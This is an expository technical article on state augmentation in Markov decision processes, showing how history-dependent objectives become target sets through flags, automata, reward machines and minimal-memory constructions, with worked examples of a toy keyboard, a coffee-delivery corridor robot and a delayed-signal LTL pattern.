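# Adding memory to the state: turning history-dependent objectives into target sets

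## Goals as target sets, and the reply that adds memory to the state

In planning, control theory and artificial intelligence, a goal is usually a set of states, called a *target set*. For a route planner, the set contains only the state of being at a given address, while for a chess program it contains every position in which the opposing king is in checkmate. An agent achieves the goal by getting the system into the target set, regardless of the path, so two routes to the same address count as the same success.

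Many objectives, however, are *history-dependent*, meaning that they can distinguish between two courses of events that end in the same state. For example, a nurse may want a patient to take a pill after a meal and not before it, or exactly once every eight hours, and looking at the patient in the evening does not show whether this happened. The standard reply is *state augmentation*, which adds a record of the past to the state. The record can be a flag, a counter or, in the extreme case, everything that has happened. The objective then becomes a set of augmented states to reach. This reply is mathematically correct, and the proof is short, but it does not settle what drawbacks the larger state has or whether the states it produces should still be called goals.

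### A goal as a region of a state space

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines goal-like behaviour in terms of states alone. Flint calls a physical system an *optimizing system* if it tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a much larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way.

Flint's simplest example is a program that computes the square root of two by starting from a guess and improving it step by step. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same number. Similarly, a group of builders shut in with their materials and a blueprint will still finish the house if an intruder knocks out a few walls at night, because they put the walls back. Billiard balls fail the test, because a ball nudged in mid-roll comes to rest somewhere else. A bottle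 cap also fails, because although it keeps the water in the bottle, the set of configurations it preserves is no smaller than the set it starts from, and a molecule placed outside does not tend to go back in.

Systems can recover from disturbances to different degrees. A ball in a valley recovers from a push but not from a barrier across the slope. Adding a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom lets the system recover from the barrier too, but changing a single bit in the robot's memory might then make the system fail. Flint acknowledges that this account is close to what mathematicians call an attractor. The clause about disturbances is useful because it makes readers ask which disturbances leave the system inside the basin, though it is arguably redundant, since those disturbances leave the tendency intact.

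The definition depends only on the state the system is in. The builders' house counts as finished whether or not they followed the safety rules, as long as the walls come out the same.

### States, histories and trajectories

The usual model for making decisions when outcomes are random is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set S of states, an initial state s₀, a set A of actions and, for every state s and action a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in each next state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Most versions also include a reward, a number the agent receives at each step.

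A *world state* is an element of S, the state space before memory is added. A *history* is the finite record of states and actions up to time t, hₜ = s₀a₀s₁a₁…sₜ. A *trajectory* is one complete course of events, finite or infinite. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It is memoryless if it uses only the present state, and history-dependent if it may use the whole history.

For a target set G of states, *reachability* is the objective of entering G at some time, with no deadline. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical version, the "goal MDP". Its goal states are absorbing, meaning the system never leaves them, and a common choice of reward gives a small penalty for each step outside them, which favours short paths. Where outcomes are random, the natural quantity to maximise is the probability of ever entering G.

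In general, an objective is the set W of trajectories that satisfy it. It has a target set among the world states if there is a set G of those states such that a trajectory belongs to W exactly when it enters G.

### An objective with no target set

Take a toy keyboard with three keys, C, D and E. The world state is the key that is down, or 0 if none is, so there are four states. At each step the player chooses the next state. The objective is to play the tune C–D–E, each key straight after the one before. Now compare two trajectories:

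- 0 C D E 0
- 0 E D C 0

The upper trajectory contains the tune and the lower one does not. Both end with no key down, so checking the last state does not distinguish them. Both also pass through all four states, so any target set that one enters, the other enters too. Therefore no set of world states captures the tune, whether the goal is to end in the set or to reach it at some point.

We need to check the visited states as well as the last one. The objective "press E at some point" also separates trajectories with the same last state, such as 0 E 0 and 0 C 0, but it has a target set containing only the state E.

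Richard Ngo gives larger examples in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). One, which comes from Rohin Shah, is a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song, and who would not settle for playing the final note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Another is a writer who wants at least one person to read a certain book every year for the next thousand years. In any given year, earlier readers may have left no trace, or someone may have forged the records, so no snapshot of the world shows whether the writer has succeeded.

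Ngo raises a technical objection in a footnote. If the laws of physics are reversible, the exact present state of the universe determines its whole past, so the snapshot does contain the answer. Ngo therefore restricts the claim to macroscopic descriptions. That seems fair, since no agent's model lists the position of every particle.

Markov rewards, which depend only on the present transition, have a similar limitation. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies a range of objectives that they cannot specify. Some recent theory instead defines goals over whole sequences of events. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), a goal is a formula about an infinite sequence of states and actions. It can require, for instance, that the first action be "right" and that the agent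 eventually reach s₁ and then s₀ at the next step.

### The reply and its proof

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) raises the question of whether, once rewards depend on history, the state space must change as well. The reply answers yes, and changes it. For finite trajectories it comes to this:

> Let W be any objective on the finite trajectories of an MDP. A second MDP, whose states are the histories of the first, has a target set G such that a trajectory satisfies W exactly when the corresponding run of the second MDP enters G. Every policy is therefore as likely to satisfy W as to reach G.

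The construction uses histories as states. From a history h with last state s, action a leads to the longer history has′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The target set G consists of the complete histories in W, where a history is complete if the episode is over. If the agent can choose between stopping and going on, the same history might be complete in one trajectory and unfinished in another, so it also needs an end mark.

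The new model is an MDP because h contains its last state, so h and a determine the probability of every successor without a separate record of earlier steps.

In the new model, the trajectory s₀a₀s₁…sₙ becomes the run h₀, h₁, …, hₙ of its prefixes, where hₙ is the whole trajectory. So if the trajectory is in W, the run ends in G. Conversely, suppose the run enters G at some step. The history at that step is complete and nothing follows it, so it must be hₙ. Since G contains only members of W, the trajectory is in W.

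A policy that chooses actions from the whole history in the old model is, unchanged, a memoryless policy in the new one. In both models, the probability of a trajectory is the product of π(aₜ | hₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) over all steps, where π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the policy picks aₜ after history hₜ. The trajectories in W therefore have the same total probability in both models, which completes the proof.

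Several papers use versions of this construction. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (2022) uses an "extended MDP" to turn the search for the best history-dependent policy into a search for an ordinary one. Wang and Li (2025), in *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator*, also take the set of histories as the new state set. Their theorem is broader because it covers dynamics as well as objectives that depend on the past.

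The proof works for any W, so the reply is general, but it is also open to the objection that it is trivial, since any behaviour then reaches some target set. The proof does require trajectories to be finite, because an endless patrol never becomes a complete history. The new model is also large. The toy keyboard has only four states and the tune only three notes, but with ten steps to a trajectory there are 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,101 histories.

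### Kinds of memory

The memory rarely needs to hold the full history. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) adapt a definition by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove to set out the conditions a smaller memory must meet. Each enlarged state must correspond to one world state and offer the same actions. Each possible move in the world must correspond to exactly one move in the enlarged model, with the same probability. The reward for an enlarged state must equal the reward that the history leading to it would earn. Under these conditions, a policy for the enlarged model has the same value as the history-dependent policy it represents, so if either is optimal, the other is too.

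The smallest addition is a *flag*, a single bit. Thiébaux and colleagues give an example with two world states, in one of which a proposition p is true. The agent earns a reward only the first time p becomes true. The world state does not record whether p has been true before, but adding a bit that does turns the two states into four, exactly one of which carries the reward. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses the same device, adding binary states to a control problem whose safety constraint applies to the whole trajectory.

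An *automaton* is a machine with finitely many memory states that moves between them according to its input. It can follow the stages of a pattern, such as how much of the tune the player has completed. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025) note in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* that in practice the automaton has far fewer states than the world. Combining the automaton with the world gives a *product MDP*, whose states are pairs of a world state and an automaton state.

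A *running total* has no fixed limit. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) adds a vector to the state that starts at zero and changes by a fixed rule at every step. Hutter (2008), in *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a clinical trial with unknown success rates, where it is enough to know how often each result has occurred, regardless of order.

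If the agent cannot see the world state, it can maintain a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden world state given the history so far. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recovers the classical result that the best policy based on beliefs does as well as the best policy based on full histories. That result applies to rewards that depend on the current hidden state. If the objective depends on the history, the agent needs a belief about the world state together with whatever memory the objective requires.

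At the far end stands the *full history*. Hutter describes it as "always sufficient but not very useful".

| Memory | What it holds | Distinct values after t steps |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | whether one event has happened | 2 |
| Automaton state | the stage of a fixed pattern | a fixed number |
| Running total | a count or a sum | t + 1 for a simple count |
| Belief state | a probability for each hidden world state | up to one per observable history |
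| Full history | everything so far | 4ᵗ on the toy keyboard |

The order is rough, because a particular process may produce only a few different beliefs, fewer than the values a long-running counter would take.

### The smallest memory that will do

The memory that must be added to the state has an exact minimum size, somewhere between a single flag and a separate memory state for each of a million histories. Two histories can share a memory state only if every possible continuation gives the same result on the objective for both. This rule goes back to the Myhill–Nerode theorem of the 1950s, which concerns the smallest automaton that recognises a given language.

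Let hu be the history h followed by the continuation u, and suppose that hu satisfies the objective but h′u does not. If the memory is in the same state after h and h′, it is also in the same state after hu and h′u, because each update depends only on the current memory state and the next input. A verdict based on the memory alone would then be the same for both, and wrong for one of them. So the memory must be in different states after h and h′.

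It is also enough to distinguish only such histories. Two histories are equivalent if no continuation separates them. Equivalent histories remain equivalent after the same step is added to both, because if a continuation separated the extended histories, that step followed by the continuation would separate the original ones. The class of the new history therefore depends only on the old class and the new step, so the classes can serve as the memory states. Bouyer, Fijalkow and colleagues (2022) construct their minimal automaton this way in *How to Play Optimally for Regular Objectives?*. The automaton is finite exactly when the number of classes is finite.

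The 1,398,101 histories fall into four classes, so four memory states are enough: no progress, C just played, C–D just played, and tune complete. Playing D–E completes the tune after C but not after a silence, E alone completes it after C–D, and a complete tune needs nothing more.

Three memory symbols are enough, because the enlarged state also contains the world state, and the memory has to separate only histories that end in the same world state. If C is down and the tune is not yet complete, the world state already shows that the player has just played C, so the memory doesn't need to store it. There are nine possible pairs of world state and class, three at D and two at each of the other states. No state has more than three, so the same three symbols work at every key.

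In *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this form for a family of partly observed worlds in which every visible move rearranges a hidden mode in a fixed way. Exact tracking takes as many memory symbols as the largest number of classes at any one observation. One of their test problems shrinks from 216 states to 25. The result assumes that the controller knows its class at the start. Otherwise, the controller generally has to track probabilities over the classes, and a finite number of memory symbols may no longer be enough.

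Ngo's thousand-year book also needs little memory. If the world state includes the date, three memory states are enough: every past year had a reader and this year already has one, every past year had a reader but this year doesn't have one yet, and some past year had no reader. The target set contains the states at the end of the thousandth year in which every year has had a reader.

Acting well can take less memory than judging a trajectory. A player who presses C from silence, D from C, E from D and then lets go will play the tune from any starting state without memory. Bouyer and colleagues find that in games against an opponent, a memory smaller than the minimal automaton can be enough to play optimally. Finding the smallest such memory is hard, because deciding whether a memory of a given size suffices for an objective is NP-complete, which means it is one of the hardest problems whose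 solutions a computer can check quickly.

### What to ask of each enlarged state

The proof shows that a target set exists, but how useful the set is depends on three further questions, whose answers vary greatly from one objective to another.

Finding the enlarged model with the fewest states is not always worthwhile. Thiébaux and colleagues describe a trade-off between the effort of producing a small model and the effort of solving a large one. Methods that list every state need the small model, but those that can ignore irrelevant variables may work with a cruder translation.

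An agent that learns by counting needs to visit the same states repeatedly. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, points out that no history ever repeats, so an agent that treats histories as states never visits the same state twice.

Too little memory is no better. In a 2008 example by Hutter, each observation is a coin flip and the reward depends on the last two flips. Hutter measures a memory by the number of bits needed to write down n steps of states and rewards. With no memory of the flips, this takes about 2n bits. Remembering one flip doesn't reduce that, but remembering two reduces it to about n. Remembering more than two only adds quantities to estimate. Even with a memory of the right size, a learner can waste data if it treats every pair of world state and automaton state as separate, because it has to relearn the same world for each automaton state. Trapasso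 and colleagues avoid this by learning the world's dynamics once and reusing them, which cut the data needed on their test problems by a factor of ten to a hundred compared with standard methods.

*What does "goal state" still mean?* Flint's definition requires a small target, a broad basin and recovery from disturbances, and an enlarged state space may or may not preserve these. A player who hits a wrong note on the toy keyboard can simply start the tune again. If the objective were to play the tune with no wrong note before it, one slip would make every target history permanently unreachable, even though the keyboard itself would be in a state from which the player could still play anything. In the thousand-year book example, the three memory states are part of the model, and nothing in the world has to correspond to them. If the early records were lost, a librarian in the last year could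 have no way of telling whether the world was in the target set.

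## Coffee delivered only after an order: a small automaton joined to the world

State augmentation needs little extra memory when the objective depends on only one or two past events. For example, suppose a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The order desk is in cell 1 and the office is in cell 5. The robot starts in cell 3 with a pot of coffee, and at each step it moves one cell left or right (a move into an end wall leaves it where it is). It has to take an order at the desk before it enters the office. If it enters the office first, it fails, even if it visits the desk later.

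The world state is the robot's cell. The run 3–4–5 fails and the run 3–2–1–2–3–4–5 succeeds, although both end in cell 5.

### The automaton

Four memory states are enough to follow the task. The automaton's input is whether the robot has just entered the desk, the office or neither, rather than the cell number. A *labelling function* L gives this input for each cell.

| Memory state | Robot enters the desk | Robot enters the office | Robot enters cell 2, 3 or 4 |
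|---|---|---|---|
| No order | order taken | failed | no order |
| Order taken | order taken | done | order taken |
| Done | done | done | done |
| Failed | failed | failed | failed |

Let δ(q, L(s′)) stand for the entry in this table for memory state q when the robot enters cell s′. For example, δ(no order, desk) = order taken.

### Joining the automaton to the corridor

The states of the product MDP are pairs of a cell and a memory state, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 of them. The robot starts in (3, no order) and has the same two actions as before. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, give the transition rule in this form:

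> P′((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Adding memory does not change how the world moves, and the memory state updates in response to the world. The target set consists of the pairs of world state and memory state in which the memory state is "done".

The successful run becomes (3, no order), (2, no order), (1, order taken), (2, order taken), (3, order taken), (4, order taken), (5, done). The robot passes through cells 2 and 3 twice, first without an order and then with one, so no pair repeats.

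If success and failure end the run, only 9 of the 20 pairs can occur. Without an order, the robot can be in cells 2, 3 and 4, but not in cell 1, because entering the desk changes the memory at once, or in cell 5, because entering the office means failure. With an order, it can be in cells 1 to 4. The other two pairs are (5, done) and (5, failed). If the robot could keep moving afterwards, 17 pairs could occur.

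A program can compute pairs as needed instead of listing all 20 in advance. The planner in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) computes product states this way. It also stops searching a branch once the automaton can no longer accept. The corridor planner could likewise stop at (5, failed).

The corridor task needs even less memory. No cell occurs in more than two of the nine reachable pairs, so by the rule for the smallest memory, a single flag for "order taken" is enough. A robot that enters cell 5 has succeeded if the flag is set and failed otherwise. The flag gives ten pairs, of which only (1, flag not set) is unreachable. The four-state version is easier to read and still works if the run continues after the robot reaches the office.

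This approach is harder to apply to larger tasks. In *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*, Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025) identify the size of the automaton as a major limit on scaling.

### Distance to the goal

The table below gives the smallest number of steps from each reachable pair to (5, done). A dash marks a pair that doesn't occur if the run stops at the office.

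| Memory state | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order | – | 5 | 6 | 7 | – |
| Order taken | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Done | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Failed | – | – | – | – | no route |

From the start, the robot needs two steps to reach the desk and four more to reach the office. In cell 4, it is one step from success if it has the order and seven steps if it doesn't.

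Cell 5 appears in both the successful and the failed pair, so the target set isn't a region of the corridor. No other set of cells separates success from the rest either. Such a set couldn't contain cells 3, 4 or 5, because the failed run 3–4–5 would enter it. It also couldn't contain cells 1 or 2, because a robot that has only walked to the desk has been through both and delivered nothing.

For the same reason, a useful distance function has to take pairs as its input. A function of the cell alone must give cell 4 a single number, but the true distance is 7 before the order and 1 after it. Averaging the two distances wouldn't help, because the average is 4 in each of cells 2, 3 and 4 and so gives no direction. The correct move in these cells is left before the order and right after it. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De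 Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same situation for a robot that must visit a red zone at some point and eventually stay in a yellow one. What the robot should do in a given place depends on whether it has already visited the red zone.

Counting steps is enough as long as the robot moves reliably. If each move goes the wrong way one time in ten, the robot's best plan is still to head left until it has the order and then right. Its probability of success, like the step count, depends on both its cell and whether it has the order. From (3, no order), it reaches the desk before entering the office by mistake with probability 81/82, or about 98.8%. From (4, no order), the probability is about 88.9%. Once it has the order, it succeeds with probability 1, because the run can end only in the office.

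"Goal state" keeps most of its ordinary meaning here. The target is a single pair, and the robot can reach it from all seven unfinished pairs. Before the robot has the order, a push from cell 3 to cell 4 sets it back one step, and a push into the office makes the run fail, as the objective requires. All this assumes that only a visit to the desk can set the memory to "order taken", because a robot that could change that entry itself would have a shorter route.

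### The robot without the memory

The player of the toy keyboard could play the tune without remembering anything, but the corridor robot needs memory to deliver an ordered coffee. It can't do so by following a fixed rule that assigns one direction to each cell. If the rule for cell 3 is "right", the robot either enters the office without an order or turns back in cell 4 and loops between cells 3 and 4. If the rule is "left", the robot can reach the desk only if the rule for cell 2 is also "left", and that rule sends it back to the desk whenever it leaves.

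Random choices help a little. A robot that tosses a fair coin at every step reaches the desk before the office half the time, and then takes 20 steps on average to get from the desk to the office. A robot that moves right only one time in ten gets the order first with probability 81/82, like the robot with unreliable motors. But it then takes 9,220 steps on average to reach the office, compared with four for a robot with the memory.

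*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) describes a learning agent that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it. The agent's state, however, shows only current requests and deliveries. It may learn to make coffee always or never, regardless of what the user asks for, depending on how often people order and how much effort a coffee takes.

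For example, suppose each wanted coffee brings a reward of 1 and making any coffee brings a penalty of 0.2. If an order is outstanding on 30% of the occasions when the agent could make coffee, an agent that doesn't track orders averages 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 per occasion by always making it, which is better than never making it. If an order is outstanding on only 10% of occasions, always making coffee loses 0.1 per occasion, so the agent stops. An agent with a variable for "ordered and not yet served" would average 0.24 in the first case and 0.08 in the second.

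Some, but not all, of Gaon and Brafman's experiments support this. In one test, the agent repeatedly chooses among several levers and earns a reward for pulling lever 1 four times in a row and then lever 3. Because there is only one world state, two standard learning algorithms that ignore history ended up pulling the same lever forever and earned nothing. With the correct automaton, the same algorithms found the best policy within 100,000 steps.

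The other test was a five-by-five grid in which a robot cleans stains and picks fruit. Under some of the reward rules, the algorithms without memory did better than versions that tried to learn the automaton from experience, which is harder than using a given one. Gaon and Brafman explain that good runs in this grid don't require different actions in the same state. The grid state also records where the stains are, so the robot can observe whether it has cleaned them. Their preliminary tests suggested that good runs of this kind become much rarer as the grid grows. Before adding memory, it seems worth asking whether two histories that end in the same world state ever require different actions.

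### Where the construction comes from

The method goes back to *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), in which Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove wanted to reward another coffee robot for delivering coffee only if someone had requested it earlier. People had solved such problems by adding variables to the state by hand, which takes considerable cleverness if the state is to stay small. Bacchus and colleagues automated this step. The designer writes the rewarded behaviour as a formula about the past, using operators such as "previously", "once" and "since", and an algorithm works out which past facts the state must include.

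The algorithm finds the relevant facts by working out, for each formula, what must have been true one step earlier. In the corridor, entering the office counts as success if, one step before, the robot had been to the desk and had not yet been to the office. Moving this condition back through cell 2, 3 or 4 leaves it unchanged. Cell 1 removes the part about the desk, which the robot is visiting then, and cell 5 makes the condition impossible to satisfy. No new conditions appear after that, so the search for relevant facts ends. The algorithm then starts from the initial state and adds only the combinations of world state and facts that some run can reach.

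The designer must also decide what counts as achieving a goal when writing the formulas. Bacchus and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for being in a goal state receives the reward at every step it spends there, which encourages it to stay. A designer who cares only about the first arrival needs a different formula, and one who wants the goal achieved from time to time, but not constantly, needs another. This issue doesn't arise in the corridor because the run ends at the office.

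Thiébaux and colleagues later used formulas that describe the future instead of the past. After each step, the program rewrites the formula into whatever remains to be done. The robot begins with "desk before office, then office". After the desk, only "office" remains, and after the office, nothing remains. Each remaining formula serves as a memory state. Because the program needs only the current formula and the new state to compute the next formula, it can build the enlarged model while it searches for a plan. The resulting model is the smallest one obtainable without exploring states that the search would otherwise have skipped, though it is not always the smallest possible.

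Toro Icarte and colleagues brought the idea into reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards without being told how the world works. Their *reward machine* is an automaton that outputs a reward at each transition. One of their examples, set in an office, has the same four states as the corridor: at the start, carrying coffee, coffee delivered, and failed. The robot fails if it steps on a decoration. A reward machine can track any pattern that a finite automaton can recognise, but it can't count events without limit.

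The automaton also lets the agent learn more from each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues' learning algorithm keeps a separate table of action values for each memory state and updates all of them after every move. If the corridor robot steps from cell 3 to cell 4 without an order, it can use the automaton to work out which memory state and reward the same step would have led to with an order. It can therefore learn something about the second half of the task before it has ever completed the first. In this tabular form, the algorithm converges to an optimal policy.

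### Partial credit from the automaton

A reward that arrives only on delivery gives a learner little to go on, since it may have to complete the whole task by accident before it learns anything. The automaton offers a way to reward progress. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, use a common version. Each memory state u gets a *potential*

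Φ(u) = number of memory states − fewest transitions from u to success,

and a move from u to u′ earns the extra reward γΦ(u′) − Φ(u), where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In the corridor's automaton, success is two transitions away from "no order" and one away from "order taken", so their potentials are 4 − 2 = 2 and 4 − 1 = 3. The potential of "done" is 4. With γ = 0.9, the shaping reward is 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 for taking the order and 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 for delivering the coffee. A step that changes only the cell has a shaping reward of −0.2 before the order and −0.3 after it.

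The formula's results depend heavily on how the designer draws the automaton. In Parac and colleagues' own example, a robot fetches coffee and takes it to an office. Their automaton has an arrow straight from the start to success, for a step in which the robot finds the coffee machine and the office at once. No place on their map contains both, but the arrow still counts as a path, so the start and the state "has coffee" get the same potential of 3. Fetching the coffee then earns −0.3, the same as wandering about without it. Without that arrow, the start would have a potential of 2 and fetching the coffee would earn 0.7, as taking the order does in the corridor.

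Parac and colleagues also deal with unreliable sensors. In one example, the robot reaches the coffee machine but its sensor reports coffee with a probability of only about 0.65, so the robot can't be sure which memory state it is in. They average the potential over the possible memory states.

Would these extra rewards change what the robot ought to do? A 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues says that they don't, if Φ is a function of the state. Automaton distance is not a function of the cell, but it is a fixed function of the augmented state, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The reason behind the theorem is that the extra rewards largely cancel. Over a run of T steps, their discounted sum is

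γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The second term is the same for every policy. The first disappears if the run never ends, or if the potential is zero in every state where it can end. In Parac and colleagues' formula, a failed state has a potential of minus infinity, or in practice a large negative number. If a run stops in a failed state and that number stays in the sum, a robot that never finishes may score higher than one whose plan nearly always succeeds but occasionally fails.

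*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) sets the potential to zero in both final states. In its office example, every way of not delivering the coffee earns the same total, and a robot that delivers gets the discounted delivery reward on top. A robot that steps on a decoration at the very start collects an extra reward of 0.9. One that wanders forever without coffee collects 0.09 per step, which also adds up to 0.9 with γ = 0.9. In the paper's experiments, this kind of shaping sped up learning considerably in two grid worlds but made no difference in the third environment, where the robot moved continuously among coloured balls and a neural network replaced the tables.

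Automaton distance is also much coarser than distance in the product. All four pairs with an order are one transition from success, although the robot may be one to four steps from the office. A designer can calculate automaton distance without knowing the corridor, but two transitions that look equally hard in the automaton may differ greatly in difficulty in the world.

*Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) shows how this can mislead a learner. A robot has 25 steps to collect an orange flag and a blue flag in either order while avoiding a yellow one. Its only reward is 1 for each flag that brings the automaton closer to success. One policy collects the blue flag after 10 steps but runs out of time before reaching the orange one. Another collects the orange flag after 16 steps and the blue one 4 steps later, which completes the task. With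 γ = 0.9, the first policy earns 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 and the second earns 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.34, so the learner favours the policy that leaves the task unfinished. The theorem doesn't apply here, because these rewards replace the original one and don't have the cancelling form.

Penalizing the robot for each step without progress makes matters worse. Under the penalty Kwon and colleagues try, the highest-scoring of their three example policies walks straight to the yellow flag, which ends the run in failure after five steps and so avoids further penalties.

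Their solution is to adjust the distances during training. If the robot succeeds too rarely, the program adds a large number to the distance of every memory state at or before the point where the robot gets stuck. In the flag example, adding 100 leaves the value of the first flag at 1 but raises the value of the second from 1 to 101. If the reward is still the drop in distance, the policy that completes the task now earns about 13.8, while the one that stops halfway still earns 0.39.

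## A signal followed by another exactly n steps later: how the added memory grows

The coffee robot needs only one extra bit because only one past event matters to its task. Some other objectives are just as short to state but need far more memory. Suppose that at each step a lamp may flash and a bell may ring, and the objective is for the bell to ring exactly n steps after a flash, infinitely often. In *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language for statements about trajectories, this objective is GF(a ∧ Xⁿb), where a means that the lamp flashes, b that the bell rings, G "always", F "eventually" and Xⁿ "n steps later". For n = 10, a standard automaton for this formula has 1,024 states.

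### Why each of the last n steps matters

In the one-time version of the objective, the bell has to ring exactly n steps after a flash at least once. Each flash starts a countdown of n steps, and several countdowns can run at once if the flashes come close together. If n = 3 and the lamp flashes only at steps 1 and 2, a ring at step 4 or 5 meets the objective, but a ring at step 6 doesn't.

Suppose two histories of the same length, in which the bell has never rung, differ somewhere in their last n steps. At one of those steps, j, the lamp flashed in the first history but not in the second. Step j + n is still in the future because j is one of the last n steps. If nothing happens in either history until the bell rings at step j + n, the ring completes the pattern in the first but not in the second. By the rule for the smallest memory, the memory must therefore be in different states after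 the two original histories.

An automaton therefore needs a separate memory state for each of the 2ⁿ possible sequences of flashes and pauses in the last n steps, plus one for "done". These states are enough, because for any older flash, the step exactly n steps later has already passed. Each extra step of delay doubles the number of sequences.

The endless version needs a different argument. Whether the pattern occurs infinitely often doesn't depend on how the trajectory began, so no continuation separates two histories. The rule would then allow a single memory state, which is too few. Schewe and Tang (2023), in *On the Succinctness of Good-for-MDPs Automata*, show for a nearly identical pattern that a deterministic automaton, in which the input alone determines each change of memory, needs at least 2ⁿ/(n + 2) states. Their proof also covers the lamp and the bell.

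The proof starts from any deterministic automaton for the endless objective. The automaton accepts a trajectory if its run visits certain "success" states infinitely often. The proof labels every state from which a run can reach a success state without first completing the pattern. Some states must remain unlabelled, because otherwise a run could go from one success state to the next forever without a single match between flash and ring, and the automaton would accept a trajectory that fails the objective.

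At least one unlabelled state also has the property that every sequence from it whose first ring completes the pattern leads to a labelled state. Otherwise, a trajectory could contain infinitely many matches and still visit success states only finitely often. Starting from this state, the automaton separates matches from misses at the first ring. Adding a counter with n + 2 states to check that the sequence is long enough gives an automaton for a one-time pattern. That automaton needs at least 2ⁿ states, so the original one needs at least 2ⁿ/(n + 2). For n = 10 this lower bound is only 86 states, but it nearly doubles with each further step of delay.

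### Eleven states instead of 1,024

Weinhuber and colleagues compare their own direct construction of an automaton for this objective with Owl, a widely used translator from LTL to automata, and with a construction called "slim". The table gives the number of states after a program has removed as many as it can.

| Delay n | Owl, reduced | Slim, reduced | Direct construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 34 | 7 |
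| 8 | 256 | 130 | 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 514 | 11 |

For a world with 1,000 states, the product with the Owl automaton has up to 1,024,000 pairs, and the product with the direct automaton has up to 11,000. The saving in work is somewhat smaller, because the direct construction also adds choices. If the agent has four actions in the world, it has up to eight in the smaller product, since it may also have to choose between two changes of memory. The smaller product therefore has at most 88,000 combinations of state and action, compared with at most 4,096,000 in the larger one.

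The eleven memory states are "not counting" and the ten stages of a single countdown. When the lamp flashes and no countdown is running, the agent may start one or ignore the flash. If the bell rings when the countdown ends, the automaton records a success and returns to "not counting". The agent may abandon a countdown at any step.

This automaton can miss matches. With n = 3, suppose the lamp flashes at steps 1 and 2 and the bell rings at step 5. An agent that started counting at step 1 gets no credit for the ring unless it restarted its count at step 2. At step 1, it may not have known which flash to count from.

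The memory therefore records which flash the agent has committed to, rather than which of the last ten steps had a flash. Two agents with the same history can be in different augmented states because they made different commitments, which could not happen with the coffee robot's memory.

### When the agent's choice loses nothing

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition for using such an automaton safely. For an MDP M and an automaton A, they compare two probabilities:

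- P_sem(M, A) is the highest probability, over all strategies in M, that the trajectory satisfies the objective.
- P_syn(M, A) is the highest probability, over all strategies in the product, that the run records infinitely many successes when the agent chooses the changes of memory as it goes along.

The automaton is *good for MDPs* if P_syn equals P_sem for every finite MDP. P_syn is never larger than P_sem, because a run records infinitely many successes only if the trajectory satisfies the objective. It can be smaller when choosing well requires knowing the future. In Hahn and colleagues' example, an automaton accepts every sequence of two symbols, but only through a run that guesses each next symbol correctly. If fair coin tosses produce the symbols, P_sem is 1 and P_syn is 0, because with probability 1 some guess will be wrong.

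Choosing a flash is safer than guessing a coin toss because a wrong choice doesn't end the run. Schewe and Tang argue roughly as follows. A run of a finite MDP under an optimal finite-memory strategy almost surely settles in a region it never leaves, where everything that can happen keeps happening. If matches occur there, some situation in the region has a fixed probability p > 0 of being followed by a particular sequence of signals that completes the pattern. The agent waits for this situation, chooses the flash in that sequence, and goes back to waiting if something else happens.

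The situation keeps recurring, so the agent has unlimited attempts. The probability of k failures in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ, which for p = 0.1 falls below 1% after 44 attempts. The agent therefore records infinitely many successes with probability 1, although it may miss most of the matches.

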